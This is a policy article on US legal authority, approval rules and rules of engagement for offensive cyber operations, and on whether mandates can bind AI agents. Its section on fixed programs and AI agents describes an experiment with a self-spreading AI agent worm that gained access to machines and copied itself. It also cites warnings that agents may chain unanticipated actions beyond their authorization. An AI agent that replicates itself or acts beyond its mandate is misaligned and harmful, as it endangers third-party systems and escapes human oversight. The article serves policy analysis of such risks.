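# Legal authority and rules of engagement for offensive cyber operations, and whether they can bind AI agents

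## What is an offensive cyber operation, and what does a mandate for one contain?

In an offensive cyber operation, a state disrupts, damages or takes control of someone else's computers and data without the owner's consent, usually in another country. Armed forces and intelligence services carry out such operations against other states and against terrorist and criminal groups. Governments restrain these operations through statutes, approvals by a president or minister, international law, military orders and lists of permitted targets. An operation's mandate is everything that authorizes and limits it. Officials built this system for human operators, but AI systems can now carry out long intrusions with little human help, and it is an open question whether anyone can write a mandate precisely enough to bind them. The United States is among the best-documented cases, though much of the US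 material is secret.

### One intrusion, three purposes

Some of the clearest public definitions come from *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, a top-secret presidential directive of 2012, known as PPD-20, that leaked in 2013. A 2018 directive, NSPM-13, has since replaced it, but the newer text is still largely secret. PPD-20 defines a cyber effect as the manipulation, disruption, denial, degradation or destruction of computers, networks or data, or of physical equipment that computers control. A cyber effects operation aims to produce such an effect or to make one possible. Cyber collection is intrusion to gather intelligence, with the intent to stay undetected. Network defense is what owners do, or allow others to do, to protect their own systems.

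When US operators reach outside government networks to stop an imminent threat or an attack already under way, PPD-20 classes the work as a defensive cyber effects operation. An offensive operation is any effects operation outside US government networks that is neither collection nor defense, regardless of technique.

Suppose an operator breaks into a server that a foreign hacking group uses. Copying the group's files would be collection, cutting off an intrusion that the group is running against American networks would be defense, and wiping the machine to weaken the group in an unrelated conflict would be offense. The break-in may be identical in all three cases until the last step. The White House's wording allows for some of this overlap. It treats collection as including both gathering information for future operations and the steps needed to avoid detection, even when those steps create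 cyber effects.

Military doctrine deals with the problem by looking to purpose. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *JP 3-12*, the joint doctrine on cyberspace operations from 2018, a mission counts as offensive or defensive according to the intent of whoever ordered it, and the actions, forces and tools involved make no difference. (The Joint Staff had updated the doctrine by 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *New DOD doctrine officially outlines and defines expeditionary cyberspace operations* (2023), but the 2018 version was then the last one open to the public.) Individual actions get a separate classification, by effect. "Cyberspace attack" takes some function away from the system's users, who will notice sooner or later. "Cyberspace exploitation" covers everything else that operators do in foreign networks, such as mapping them, gaining access and putting tools in place. An offensive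 mission can therefore run for months without a single attack in this sense. (Which cyber operations are attacks in the sense of the law of armed conflict is a different and disputed matter.)

A complete record of an operator's commands would therefore often not show what kind of operation it was, and one would need the order to find out.

### From reconnaissance to withdrawal

US Cyber Command launched Operation Glowing Symphony against the media arm of the Islamic State (ISIS) in November 2016. The operation is a useful example because participants have talked about it. Its goal, according to WNYC's *How The U.S. Hacked ISIS*, was to "deny, degrade and disrupt" the group's media work.

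An operation of this kind begins with reconnaissance, in which operators learn what is on the target's network and how its parts depend on each other. The unit in charge, Joint Task Force ARES, worked out that the group's servers, accounts and websites depended on about ten nodes. The next step is access, the first entry into a system. Operators then move from machine to machine, because the first one they enter is seldom the one that matters, and each may hold passwords or connections that lead to the next. In the account that KLCC (2019) broadcast, the preparation took months, as operators mapped the network, planted malware, and stole passwords and encryption keys without being noticed.

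The next stage is the effect. On the chosen night, the operators logged in through ISIS members' own login screens, and Cyber Command took drives and servers offline. It also gathered intelligence, according to NPR's *Newly Released Government Documents Detail U.S. Cyberoffensive On ISIS* (2020), so a single set of intrusions served two of the purposes above. In the last stage, withdrawal, operators check what they achieved and either remove their tools or leave some access in place for later. Effects may continue after withdrawal, and the Defense Department distinguishes those that the operator can recall or terminate from those that nobody can take back after execution.

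Operators in Glowing Symphony selected each target account in advance, KCUR (2019) reported, and the list filled a sheet of paper three feet by seven. General Tim Haugh, then the task force's deputy commander, compared it to a very large bingo card. Each number stood for a person, such as an editor, and all the accounts, network addresses and online identities he used, according to NPR Illinois.

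Planners often cannot list in advance every system on the way to a target. Reconnaissance is meant to find machines they do not yet know about. To gain access, the operator may go through what the doctrine calls "intermediary" nodes, which belong to neither the operator nor the adversary. Movement adds many unlisted systems, since an operator often learns that a machine exists only after entering the one before it. The effect can also reach systems nobody named, because damage may spread through links the planners did not see. Withdrawal adds few new systems, although the operator may have to clean up on every machine the earlier stages touched.

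The Defense Department classifies these systems by color. Blue cyberspace is what the United States and its partners protect, and anything else the department may have orders to protect. Red cyberspace is what an adversary owns or controls. Control means directing a system to the exclusion of others, so a hidden presence on someone else's server is not enough. Everything else is gray. A rented server that held an ISIS editor's videos alongside the files of a hundred other customers would presumably be gray, or at best partly red.

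Each of these machines is also located in some country. ISIS material depended on infrastructure in several countries, including US allies, and the National Security Archive's *Joint Task Force ARES and Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* (2018) notes that this caused political trouble for policymakers. The Washington Times (2017), relaying reporting by The Washington Post, said Pentagon officials listed about three dozen countries besides Iraq and Syria that might host the group's servers, notified about 15 of them, and pursued targets in five or six. A former official asked how Americans would react if an ally did the same to servers in the United States without warning. Officials had time to look up and debate the locations of these possible targets, but they would not have that time for a machine discovered partway through an intrusion.

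### The layers of a mandate

A mandate is usually spread across several documents, from the general to the specific, and each settles a different question.

| Layer | Question | Who usually answers it in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic legal power | May this organization conduct operations of this kind at all? | Congress, within the Constitution |
| Policy approval | Is this operation worth its risks? | The president, or an official with delegated power, after interagency review |
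| International law | What does the state owe the target state, other states and civilians? | Government and military lawyers, who advise those in command |
| Operation order | Which unit does what, to what end and when? | The president or defense secretary, then commanders down the chain |
| Rules of engagement (ROE) | When, where, against whom and how may the unit act? | The defense secretary and commanders, with legal advice |
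| Target list | Which persons, systems or facilities may the unit act against? | Targeting staffs propose and check; commanders approve |
| Review of collateral effects | What else is likely to suffer, and is that acceptable? | Planners estimate; the commander decides |

The first of these layers is section 394 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, in which Congress set out the military's power. The defense secretary is to make the forces ready for cyber operations and to conduct them "when appropriately authorized to do so". This power covers preparatory work in places where no hostilities are taking place, which matters because so much of an operation is preparation. But the section also says that nothing in it authorizes any specific operation, so that authorization has to come from elsewhere.

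PPD-20 set rules for policy approval. The president personally had to approve any operation, including collection, that was reasonably likely to have "significant consequences", meaning loss of life, serious retaliation against the United States, significant damage to property, or serious harm to foreign policy or the economy. Below that threshold, officials still had to weigh a proposal's risks, the intrusiveness of its methods, its location, and the identity of the network owners and users it would affect. The White House also told agencies to make all reasonable efforts to identify the owners and locations of the targets "and related infrastructure", which an agency can do only for infrastructure it already knows about.

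In the same directive, the president committed the government to meeting its obligations under international law, including those on sovereignty and neutrality, the rules most relevant to systems in third states. The law of armed conflict also applies during an armed conflict.

The military layers depend on one another. An offensive mission needs a properly coordinated order, and the commander and staff must understand which actions it permits, since permission to explore a network does not include permission to shut it down. ROE then restrict the means and may, for instance, confine a unit to actions that will probably cause little or no collateral harm. Each target on the target list has a folder of technical details, such as network addresses and hardware and software configurations. Even when a target is on the joint list, a commander may engage it only if doing so fits the objectives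 and ROE of an execute order.

The review of collateral effects comes last in the table, but planners have to begin it well before final approval. It includes two separate tests. The commander uses the collateral effects estimate to judge how much risk the operation carries and whether it stays within policy. The law of war also requires proportionality, meaning that the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Under Defense Department doctrine, an operation that passes the estimate can still fail the proportionality test, where that rule applies.

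None of the seven layers lists the routes an operator may take to a target. The target list names end points, and the other layers cover kinds of action, degrees of risk and areas. The unclassified doctrine comes closest to regulating the intrusion path by instructing the joint commander to identify the physical and logical boundaries within which forces operate, and by setting a general rule that forces working outside the department's own networks stay in red and gray cyberspace. A classified appendix may go further, but under the public text the operator chooses the path within those boundaries.

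### Fixed programs and AI agents

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and takes many steps toward a goal with little or no human input. The model receives a goal and a description of the situation, chooses an action such as running a software tool, reads the result, and chooses again. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, a US government notice from January 2026, similarly refers to systems that plan and take autonomous actions affecting real-world systems. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with the US National Security Agency and other allied agencies, adds that agents pursue "underspecified objectives", meaning that a person states the aim and the agent supplies the steps. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026)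 reports that the US military is increasingly interested in such capabilities.

Ordinary malware cannot devise its own methods as an AI agent can. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the difference between encoded and generated logic. WannaCry, the worm that disrupted British hospitals in 2017, carried a set of break-in methods fixed by its makers at design time, and it failed where those methods did not fit. An agent works out an approach to each machine from what it observes there, and revises the approach if it fails. Older security automation was more like WannaCry. It ran predefined workflows and adapted only when people updated its rules by hand (*LLM agents security duality*, 2026).

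To see whether a self-spreading agent was practical, Guan and colleagues built one and released it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines. On average, it gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. By reading security advisories during the run, it also exploited three weaknesses published after its underlying model's training ended. The researchers had planted common weaknesses throughout the network, so the success rate is a poor guide to how such an agent would fare against a careful defender. The experiment still matters for a mandate because nobody had scripted the routes the agent took.

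A fixed program can still spread widely. NotPetya, another worm from 2017, caused more than $10 billion in damage around the world. But reviewers can inspect a fixed program before it is used. The Defense Department expects the developers of a cyber capability to document the conditions it relies on, which can be as specific as the serial number of a piece of hardware, and evaluators check them. Other things being equal, the department prefers tools that depend on few such conditions, or that an operator can reconfigure. An agent meets this preference better than any fixed program could, because it can adapt to what it finds. That adaptability also leaves reviewers less to examine beforehand, since much of what the agent will do depends on machines that no one has looked at yet.

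An AI agent may be closer to a human operator than to a conventional hacking tool, because it also chooses each step based on what the last one revealed. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes conventional tools as a "passive instrument" of the operator's intent, and the mandate binds the operator. Operators can recognize that a server looks like a hospital's, stop, and ask. The doctrine relies on this, treating consultation with lawyers as essential during execution as well as planning. It is much less certain that an agent would stop at the same server. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may chain actions in sequences nobody anticipated, and that governance designed for people does not always work for agents.

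A mandate written before an operation can specify the target and put certain objects off limits, but it cannot list the machines that an agent will discover on the way. Each time the agent reaches one, it must be clear whether the mandate covers that machine. Can the mandate's wording settle this if no person is there to apply it?

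## Who can approve a US offensive cyber operation?

A US offensive cyber operation needs approval from the president or an official to whom the president has delegated that power, usually the defense secretary. In 2018 the first Trump administration moved much of the decision-making from the White House to the Defense Department, and in 2022 the Biden administration reportedly moved a little of it back. Most of the current rules are secret, and the last set the public can read in full is Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20). Supporters of the later changes wanted to avoid the kind of review it required.

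### When the president had to decide under PPD-20

Under PPD-20, any operation reasonably likely to have "significant consequences" needed the president's approval, whether it was categorized as collection, defense or offense. The White House let the head of the agency that wanted to run the operation decide whether it met this test. An agency head who thought such consequences unlikely therefore had no duty under this rule to take the operation to the president. The directive also had no specific procedure for revisiting that decision if operators found something alarming partway through.

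Any effects operation likely to touch systems inside the United States also needed the president's approval. For effects abroad, the government had to obtain consent from each country where it expected them and from each country hosting American computers used in the operation. There were three exceptions to the consent requirement. The president could approve a military action that authorized operations without consent, provided that departments coordinated on targets, geographic areas, levels of effect and degrees of risk. In self-defense, the government could act first and notify the country afterwards. The president could also waive consent in a particular case, on the recommendation of senior officials, if the need was great enough. Operation Glowing Symphony took place while PPD-20 was in force, so the argument over ISIS servers in allied countries was probably about how to apply these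 provisions.

| Situation | Who had to approve under PPD-20 |
|---|---|
| Any operation reasonably likely to have significant consequences | The president |
| Effects operation likely to produce effects inside the United States | The president, except in an emergency |
| Effects operation without the consent of an affected country | The president, for that case or as part of a military action; self-defense was an exception |
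| Emergency action against an imminent threat or ongoing attack | The defense secretary or another agency head, who then reported to the president |
| Other operations | The agency, under its existing powers and after coordination with other departments |

The secretary could use the emergency power only to prevent imminent loss of life or damage with lasting national impact. The action had to use nonlethal means and be unlikely to have significant consequences, so an operation that normally needed the president's approval because of its likely consequences still needed it in an emergency.

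The directive also did not apply to the "simple transit" of data or commands through a network, as long as the transit had no effect on that network. It therefore did not require Germany's consent for a command to pass through a German internet exchange. But breaking into a German server to use it as a stepping stone probably fell under the directive, even if the operators damaged nothing there, because effects operations include those that only make an effect possible. Whether Germany had to consent would then depend on whether taking control of the server was itself an effect. The definition of an effect includes "manipulation", which suggests that it was.

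### How interagency review worked

Below the president, review ran through the committees of the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defense policy. Under PPD-20, it started with a Cyber Operations Policy Working Group. The group took up policy questions that departments or White House staff raised, such as whether to make an exception to one of the directive's principles, but it did not run operations. If its members could not agree, the dispute went to a more senior interagency committee, then to the Deputies Committee of second-ranking officials, and then to the Principals Committee, where cabinet members sit. Legal disagreements went to the departments' chief lawyers or to the Justice Department.

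While planning each effects operation, agencies also had to coordinate with the State Department and with the intelligence station chief in every country where they would operate or expected effects. Reviewers considered, among other things, whether the United States would lose a source of intelligence and whether the operation would set a precedent that other governments might follow.

Critics later described this as a system that required consensus, according to a public source that the Stanford scholar Herb Lin cites in *President Biden's Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations* (2022). The directive's text does not go quite that far, since it gives no department a formal veto. But a department that objected could push the question up through several levels of committee. If the operation depended on a temporary weakness in the target's defenses, the delay could work much like a veto,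 because the weakness might be gone before a decision.

The White House also told departments to propose "levels of delegation" for effects operations, and it wanted each policy decision to be broad enough to guide later proposals with the same risks. In principle, officials could have built up precedents and stopped arguing over every case. But the military carried out very few cyber operations before 2018, according to DefenseScoop's *Are DOD's rules of engagement in cyberspace too limited?*, and experts told the outlet that the main reason was a lack of clear authority.

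### What Congress changed

Congress addressed the problem in August 2018, in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019. Section 1632 of the act rewrote what is now section 394 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code. The 2015 version covered military cyber operations in response to malicious cyber activity by a foreign power. The new version added clandestine operations and operations outside hostilities.

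It also classified a clandestine military cyber operation as a "traditional military activity". The phrase comes from the law governing covert action, meaning government activity intended to influence events abroad while hiding the US role. The president must sign a written finding for a covert action, and the government must report it to the intelligence committees of Congress. Traditional military activities are exempt. A secret cyber operation against a country with which the United States is at peace looks much like covert action, and before 2018 other agencies could object on that ground. Gary Corn, formerly Cyber Command's top lawyer, told DefenseScoop that Congress was removing obstacles that officials perceived in domestic law, including this one.

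The change made real delegation possible. Before it, an operation that might count as covert action might have needed the president's signature, even if he had delegated authority to the defense secretary. Under section 394, either the president or the secretary can authorize a clandestine operation. The operation must serve one of several broad purposes, such as carrying out an approved military plan or defending against malicious cyber activity. Covert cyber operations by the CIA still require a presidential finding.

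Section 1636 of the 2019 act makes it US policy to use all instruments of national power, including offensive cyber capabilities, against foreign cyberattacks intended to cause casualties, disrupt democratic society or government, threaten the armed forces' command and freedom of movement, or do harm comparable to an armed attack. The section does not authorize anyone to launch an operation.

Section 1642 applies when the "National Command Authority", an older military term for the president and the defense secretary, determines that Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign" of cyberattacks against the US government or people. It may then authorize the defense secretary, acting through the head of Cyber Command, to take "appropriate and proportional action in foreign cyberspace" to disrupt, defeat and deter the attacks. Congress added that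 the section does not affect the War Powers Resolution, which limits the president's power to enter hostilities, or the 2001 authorization to use military force. DefenseScoop's description of the section as essentially an authorization to use force in cyberspace is therefore too strong.

Congress extended this approach in the 2023 act by dropping the list of four countries. The president may authorize Cyber Command to respond if he determines that *any* foreign power is conducting such a campaign against the government or critical infrastructure. A year later, Congress also allowed the defense secretary to conduct "detection, monitoring, and other operations in cyberspace" against Mexican criminal organizations that smuggle drugs, people or weapons across the border. That provision requires no finding of a campaign, and the secretary has to consult Mexico only "as appropriate".

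### What Congress gets to know

These laws require the Defense Department to inform Congress, nearly always afterwards, but none gives Congress a vote on an individual operation. Under section 395, the secretary must notify the defense committees in writing within 48 hours of a "sensitive military cyber operation". The term covers only certain operations against a terrorist organization or country that US forces are not openly fighting. Section 396 requires the secretary to report the results of legal reviews of cyber weapons each quarter, and the use of such a weapon within 48 hours.

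Under the 2020 act, when the president delegates power over military cyber operations to the secretary, the secretary has 15 days to inform the armed services committees. The same deadline applies whenever the secretary uses the delegated power to approve a concept of operations, an outline of what forces will do and why. The notice must describe the authorized activities, military objectives and relevant orders, and list the countries in which forces may use the authority.

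The U.S. Code also requires an annual report on every named military cyber effects operation, unless Congress has already received notice of it. For each operation, the secretary must describe the methods used and identify the infrastructure on which it took place. This is close to a description of the intrusion path, but the secretary provides it only after the operation is over, and the report may be classified.

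These duties are useful only if the notices are informative. In its 2025 *Advance Policy Questions for Katherine Sutton*, the Senate Armed Services Committee complained that notices of sensitive operations "continue to be vague" and do not tell it enough for adequate oversight. It also said the department was often several years late with cyber reports required by law. Sutton, then a nominee and later the department's top cyber policy official, promised to provide enough information. The committee has access to classified material, so its complaint is better evidence of how the system works than the wording of the statutes.

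### What NSPM-13 delegates

The first Trump administration issued NSPM-13 after Congress passed the 2019 act. The public knows about the memorandum from officials' statements, people who worked with it, and press reports.

In March 2020, the Defense Department's general counsel gave the fullest official description of the memorandum, saying that it allows the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defense secretary for "time-sensitive military operations in cyberspace", according to MeriTalk. According to Lin, a member of the Joint Staff said that whoever receives the authority can make coordination and approval decisions that the National Security Council (NSC) would otherwise make. Corn, writing in 2021, likewise described "a coordination and approval process run by the delegee, not the NSC".

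The secretary therefore seems to decide both whether to go ahead and how much consultation is enough, and control over consultation may matter more. Under PPD-20, an objecting department could take its case to a White House committee, but under NSPM-13, by these accounts, it goes to the department that wants to carry out the operation. Other agencies still have a role, since NSPM-13 includes steps to keep one agency's operation from damaging another's.

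The 2020 act requires the secretary to report each concept of operations together with its activities, objectives and countries, so the secretary presumably approves operations in those terms when delegating authority. One approval might cover many intrusions over a long period, which would suit persistent engagement, Cyber Command's practice of staying in continual contact with adversaries. The approval might also limit where operators can go. If it covers five countries and an operator discovers that the next server on the route is in a sixth, the operator would have to stop or ask for more authority, provided the list binds operators as well as informing Congress.

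The president still keeps some decisions. A Joint Staff official said in 2018 that "some things are always going to stay at the presidential level" and that senior leaders decide which ones after discussing the risks. Lin heard much the same from people involved in writing the policy, but he was not very reassured, because the public cannot tell which decisions stay with the president.

For a long time Congress could not tell either. In February 2019 the top Democrat and Republican on the House Armed Services Committee and the leaders of its subcommittee on emerging threats asked the president in writing for the memorandum. After months without an answer, lawmakers used the 2020 act to require the administration to hand it over. Representative Jim Langevin, one of the signers, told MeriTalk that the administration took more than 17 months to provide the documents Congress needed for oversight.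 After reading the memorandum, he was "more confident that the necessary checks are in place". Langevin was a Democrat who had fought the administration for access, so his opinion carries some weight. But he could not describe the checks, and the public has little else to judge them by.

### The 2022 revision and the argument over speed

In spring 2022, after reports that the Biden administration was reconsidering NSPM-13, Representative Mike Gallagher, a Republican, and Senator Angus King, an independent, wrote to the president to oppose any weakening of the policy. They co-chaired the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to recommend a national cyber strategy. In their letter, reproduced in WisPolitics' *Cyberspace solarium co-chairs urge President Biden to maintain cyberdeterrence posture* (2022), they argued that Congress had passed sections 1632, 1636 and 1642 to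 speed up offensive operations, and that NSPM-13 had done so. They cited reports that the military had used the new process "with great effect" against Russian influence operations around the 2018 and 2020 elections. They feared that slowing the process would signal to adversaries that the United States was unwilling to use its cyber forces.

The other side worried about the effects on third states and intelligence collection. An operation that reaches into allied countries can cause political trouble, as Glowing Symphony did. If it passes through a server that another US agency is secretly monitoring, that agency may also lose its access. Early reports suggested that the State Department would gain more say over whether and how to warn a country before US operators entered its networks.

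The Washington Post described a more modest change in May 2022. Lin quotes the newspaper as saying that the Defense Department could previously override a State Department objection "without explanation and without the White House's knowledge". Under the revision, the Defense Department would have to keep the State Department and the White House informed of Cyber Command's reasons for going ahead, but the State Department would not gain a veto. The Post's account appeared while the decision was still pending, and the government has not published the final terms.

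If the newspaper's report was accurate, Gallagher and King, who wrote before the details came out, had less reason to worry than they thought. But Gallagher also made a narrower objection that is harder to dismiss. He opposed bringing in other agencies "in the midst of the execution phase", when a team may already be inside a network and every hour adds to the risk of discovery. A former military cyber official described a similar problem to DefenseScoop. If Cyber Command needs to act at night or on a weekend, the civilians it must consult may be at home, leaving it to wait or break the rules.

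Lieutenant General William Hartman, then acting head of Cyber Command, told a Senate subcommittee in April 2025 that NSPM-13 had increased the command's ability to execute cyber operations "tenfold". That increase started from a very low base and shows little about results. In 2020, Langevin had asked for measures of success beyond a count of operations. Experts told DefenseScoop that a shortage of trained personnel, more than a lack of authority, had held the command back since 2018.

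It is also unclear whether faster approval has deterred anyone. In June 2025, when NSPM-13 was almost seven years old, Representative Don Bacon, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for military cyber operations, said China was "no longer deterred in the cyber domain". Bacon blamed rules of engagement that he considered still too restrictive. He may be right, but his complaint fits poorly with the argument that the policy was an essential deterrent. The public record cannot settle the question, because the operations and most of their results are secret.

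Lin thinks the two sides were arguing about the wrong thing, and that the policy should instead state which few operations need the president's approval. Presidents keep control of nuclear weapons because any use risks escalation that only an elected leader should accept. A cyber operation can be so slight that nobody notices it, and most don't justify the president's time. His list would include anything that could reasonably be expected to affect an adversary's nuclear command and control, but not most operations against space systems. He accepts that others might draw the line elsewhere, but his main point is that the government should draw it in public.

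This seems right but incomplete. Lin sorts operations by their expected effects, while the State Department was largely concerned about the route they take. An operation with trivial effects on its target can still cross an ally's networks. A rule based on the countries and systems involved would be more useful for that kind of risk than one based on severity.

Corn argues for delegation on different grounds. He considers a process badly designed if participants can block a decision without being accountable for the outcome, and he thinks leaders should set the intent centrally and let others carry it out. Thomas Wingfield, a former deputy assistant defense secretary for cyber policy, told DefenseScoop that oversight could loosen as forces got better at finding the right target, reaching it and containing the damage. He also suggested that AI could give senior officials a clearer view of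 operations and that planners could "build in limitations", so that operators would spend less time reporting and waiting for permission. His proposal depends on someone being able to specify those limitations in advance, even for servers that nobody expected.

### Where things stand in late 2026

NSPM-13 appears to have remained the basic framework at least through 2025. Hartman described it as a working process that April, and in December the Congressional Research Service (2025) still traced the defense secretary's additional authority to the 2018 delegation. Sutton had told senators in May that it was time to reevaluate both the memorandum and the 2018 law on traditional military activities, partly because of AI and faster attacks. In April 2026 her office was still writing the department's new cyber strategy, according to AFCEA's *The Pentagon Is Working on Its Cyber Strategy and Action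 Plan*. Her review may have led to changes in NSPM-13 that are not public, since an amendment could be as secret as the original.

A reference to "NSPM-13" made after June 2026 might mean a different memorandum if it gives no year, because President Trump began a new series of national security memoranda in his second term. By that month, the series had reached the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), which concerns the defense of the government's own national security systems.

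Cyber operations have become a larger part of conventional warfare. At the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Special Operations Command* (2026), the chairman, Roger Wicker, described how planners had built cyber effects into several recent operations from the beginning. Senator Jack Reed added that Cyber Command was deeply engaged in the war with Iran. Separate approval is probably less important in such cases. PPD-20 already let commanders use effects operations specified in a military action that the president had approved, once other departments had coordinated on it. If NSPM-13 has a similar provision, which is likely but unconfirmed, the order for the wider campaign may also authorize the cyber operations within it.

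Outside a campaign of that kind, the president still has a visible role. In January 2026, before he took over Cyber Command, Joshua Rudd answered written questions from the Senate Armed Services Committee (*Advance Policy Questions for Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd*). He wrote that if an adversary launched a destructive cyberattack on the United States, the command's national mission force would track the attackers, evict them from American networks and, "when directed by the President", retaliate against them. This fits the idea that the White House still decides on serious retaliation, although a nominee's written answer is weak evidence for the terms of a classified policy.

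The best-known cyber provisions of the 2026 defense act concern organization and money. One requires Cyber Command to set up planning and budgeting processes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The act also protects the arrangement in which one officer leads both Cyber Command and the National Security Agency, and it gives the command about $73 million for digital operations, The Record reported. The shared leadership has some effect on approval. When an operation would sacrifice an intelligence source, the same officer is responsible for both the operation and much of the intelligence, so one office can settle part of the interagency dispute.

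For 2027, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a new under secretary of defense for cyber, information and networks. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Contractors at the Keyboard?* (2026), the committee's bill might also let contractors do the "hands-on-keyboard" work of hacking adversaries, which is now reserved for uniformed personnel. That would change who carries out an operation, but someone in government would presumably still have to approve it.

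The text of NSPM-13 is still classified, and so are the terms of the 2022 revision, the list of decisions reserved for the president, and the concepts of operations that the secretary approves. Notices to Congress about particular operations are generally secret too. Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) notes that the August 2026 memorandum on private companies, much of which is public, also has a classified annex. PPD-20 is still classified, although anyone can read it online. An outsider can therefore tell that the defense secretary may approve some offensive operations alone, but not whether shutting down a foreign power company's billing system, for example, would be one of them.

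## How does persistent engagement change what is approved?

Persistent engagement is US Cyber Command's doctrine of countering rival states' hackers continuously, inside foreign networks if necessary, instead of waiting for an attack serious enough to justify a response. It requires officials to approve whole campaigns as well as single operations, and to let operators break into networks before anyone knows which targets will matter. Critics worry about escalation and about intrusions into allied countries. There is little public evidence of how well the doctrine works.

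### Why Cyber Command stopped waiting

U.S. Cyber Command published the doctrine in March 2018 in a 12-page vision paper, *Achieve and Maintain Cyberspace Superiority*, according to the National Security Archive (2018). In it, commanders warned that the United States risked losing its superiority and proposed to shape adversaries' behavior through persistent operations. In *Department of Defense unveils new cyber strategy*, Pomerleau (2018) quoted General Paul Nakasone, the command's new leader, putting the idea more simply: "the adversary never rests, so why would we ever rest". The commanders wanted forces to operate globally and without pause, as close as possible to where hostile activity starts, and to move "seamlessly" between defense and offense, which PPD-20 had treated as separate categories.

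Later that year the Department of Defense (2018) adopted a similar idea in its cyber strategy. Its forces would "defend forward" to "disrupt or halt malicious cyber activity at its source", even when that activity fell below the level of armed conflict. In 2015 the department had only told forces to "be prepared" to defend the country, as War on the Rocks' *Defending Forward* pointed out. The public summary does not define defending forward, as an analysis in Lawfare noted at the time. The "source" could be a computer in a Russian military unit's building, or a rented server in the Netherlands that the unit uses.

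Michael Fischerkeller of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research center, and Richard Harknett of the University of Cincinnati have made the fullest case for persistent engagement. Cyber Command consulted Harknett on the doctrine, so they are advocates more than outside judges. In *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics, and Escalation* (2018), they start from the fact that networks are interconnected. A state cannot withdraw behind a border, so it is in constant contact with its rivals. New weaknesses keep appearing, and no advantage lasts. Rivals can therefore keep trying with little effort, and each success is too small to count as an armed attack.

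But the successes add up. China obtained data on the F-35 and F-22 fighters, and North Korea used the bank messaging system SWIFT to steal money that the two authors think probably helped pay for its nuclear weapons. A state that responds only to armed attacks will never respond to operations like these, and will slowly lose power.

Fischerkeller and Harknett (2021) argue in *Initiative Persistence as the Central Approach for US Cyber Strategy* that deterrence does not help much, because a threat works only if the target expects to lose more than it would gain by acting. They say years of sanctions, indictments and public accusations had not raised the expected loss that far. They accept that deterrence seems to have prevented cyber operations as damaging as an armed attack.

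This argument is persuasive about the harm of waiting but weaker on the remedy. A country that is losing secrets can also protect them better. The argument includes a call for stronger defenses, but it does not show that an extra team of experts does more good in a Russian network than in an American one.

### From one operation to a campaign

An official can approve a single operation when planners know the target, as they did in Operation Glowing Symphony. A force in constant contact with its rivals often cannot wait for approval of each target, because hacking groups change servers quickly and an approval for one server may be out of date before anyone signs it. The natural solution is to approve the whole campaign and let commanders choose targets within it. This became easier once NSPM-13 let the president delegate decisions to the defense secretary.

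Real approvals are secret, so the comparison below is a reconstruction from the doctrine and from what the secretary must report to Congress. The actual approvals may differ.

| Item | Approval for one operation | Approval for a campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Take a hacking group's server offline | Keep a rival's hacking units from working effectively |
| Target | Named machines or accounts | An organization or kind of activity; planners add machines as they find them |
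| Place | Countries where planners expect this operation to run | A list of countries that operators may use as needed |
| Time | A date or short window | Months or years |
| Access | Operators break in to reach this target | Operators break in early and keep access that may prove useful |
| Effects | One described effect | A range of effects with an upper limit |
| Risk review | Reviewers examine this target and its connections | Reviewers examine typical cases; commanders check each target later |
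| End | The operators achieve the effect or give up | The authority expires or an official withdraws it |

The biggest change is that the senior official who accepts the risk no longer knows which machine is the target, as they would in a single operation. In a campaign, that official knows only the type of machine, and someone more junior decides whether a particular server fits. If the approval wrongly assumes, for example, that one hosting company works only for the hackers, that mistake could affect dozens of intrusions.

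Early access is harder to judge. In 2018 the Department of Defense said it would prepare cyber capabilities for use in a crisis or conflict. According to the Lawfare analysis, "prepare" is broad enough to include holding targets at risk, which means keeping access to a system so that operators can damage it later. Operators might enter a foreign railway's network in peacetime without knowing whether the railway will matter in a war. The approving official has to decide whether a possible future use justifies a definite intrusion. If the railway's staff find the intruders, they cannot easily tell whether the purpose is spying or preparing an attack.

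An official could limit this risk by approving access and effects separately. Joint doctrine already distinguishes permission to explore a network from permission to shut it down, so a campaign approval could allow wide exploration while reserving any disruption for a later decision. This would control whether operators disrupt a network, but not which systems they pass through to reach it.

### With and without an invitation

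Cyber Command also works in foreign networks by invitation. In a "hunt forward" operation, a partner government lets an American team search its networks for hostile activity. According to the Department of Defense's *2023 DOD Cyber Strategy Summary*, the command has run these operations regularly since 2018 and has built closer relationships with several countries, including Ukraine. The partner learns about its weaknesses, and the Americans learn what tools their rivals use.

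Approval is simpler in these cases because the host can decide which systems the team may enter and when it must leave. But a ministry's permission to enter its own network doesn't cover the network of a nearby private hosting company. It also doesn't cover a server in a third country from which an intruder is sending commands, so entering that server would be an intrusion.

Without an invitation, an official has to justify an operation by what the adversary is doing. This is hardest when the operation targets a server in a third country, because that country may have done nothing wrong and the server's owner may not know that a customer is a hacker. Jason Healey, a scholar of cyber conflict, supported Cyber Command's more active approach in The Cipher Brief in 2018, but complained that its vision ignored the risks of operating in "potentially friendly nations".

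Fischerkeller and Harknett treat passing through other parties' systems, which they call "compounding", as an ordinary move in the competition. They describe how states behave and do not discuss whether the host has a right to object. An official can restrict the route without settling the legal question of whether such an intrusion violates sovereignty. A campaign approval could require consent from certain countries or exclude their networks.

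### Unwritten limits

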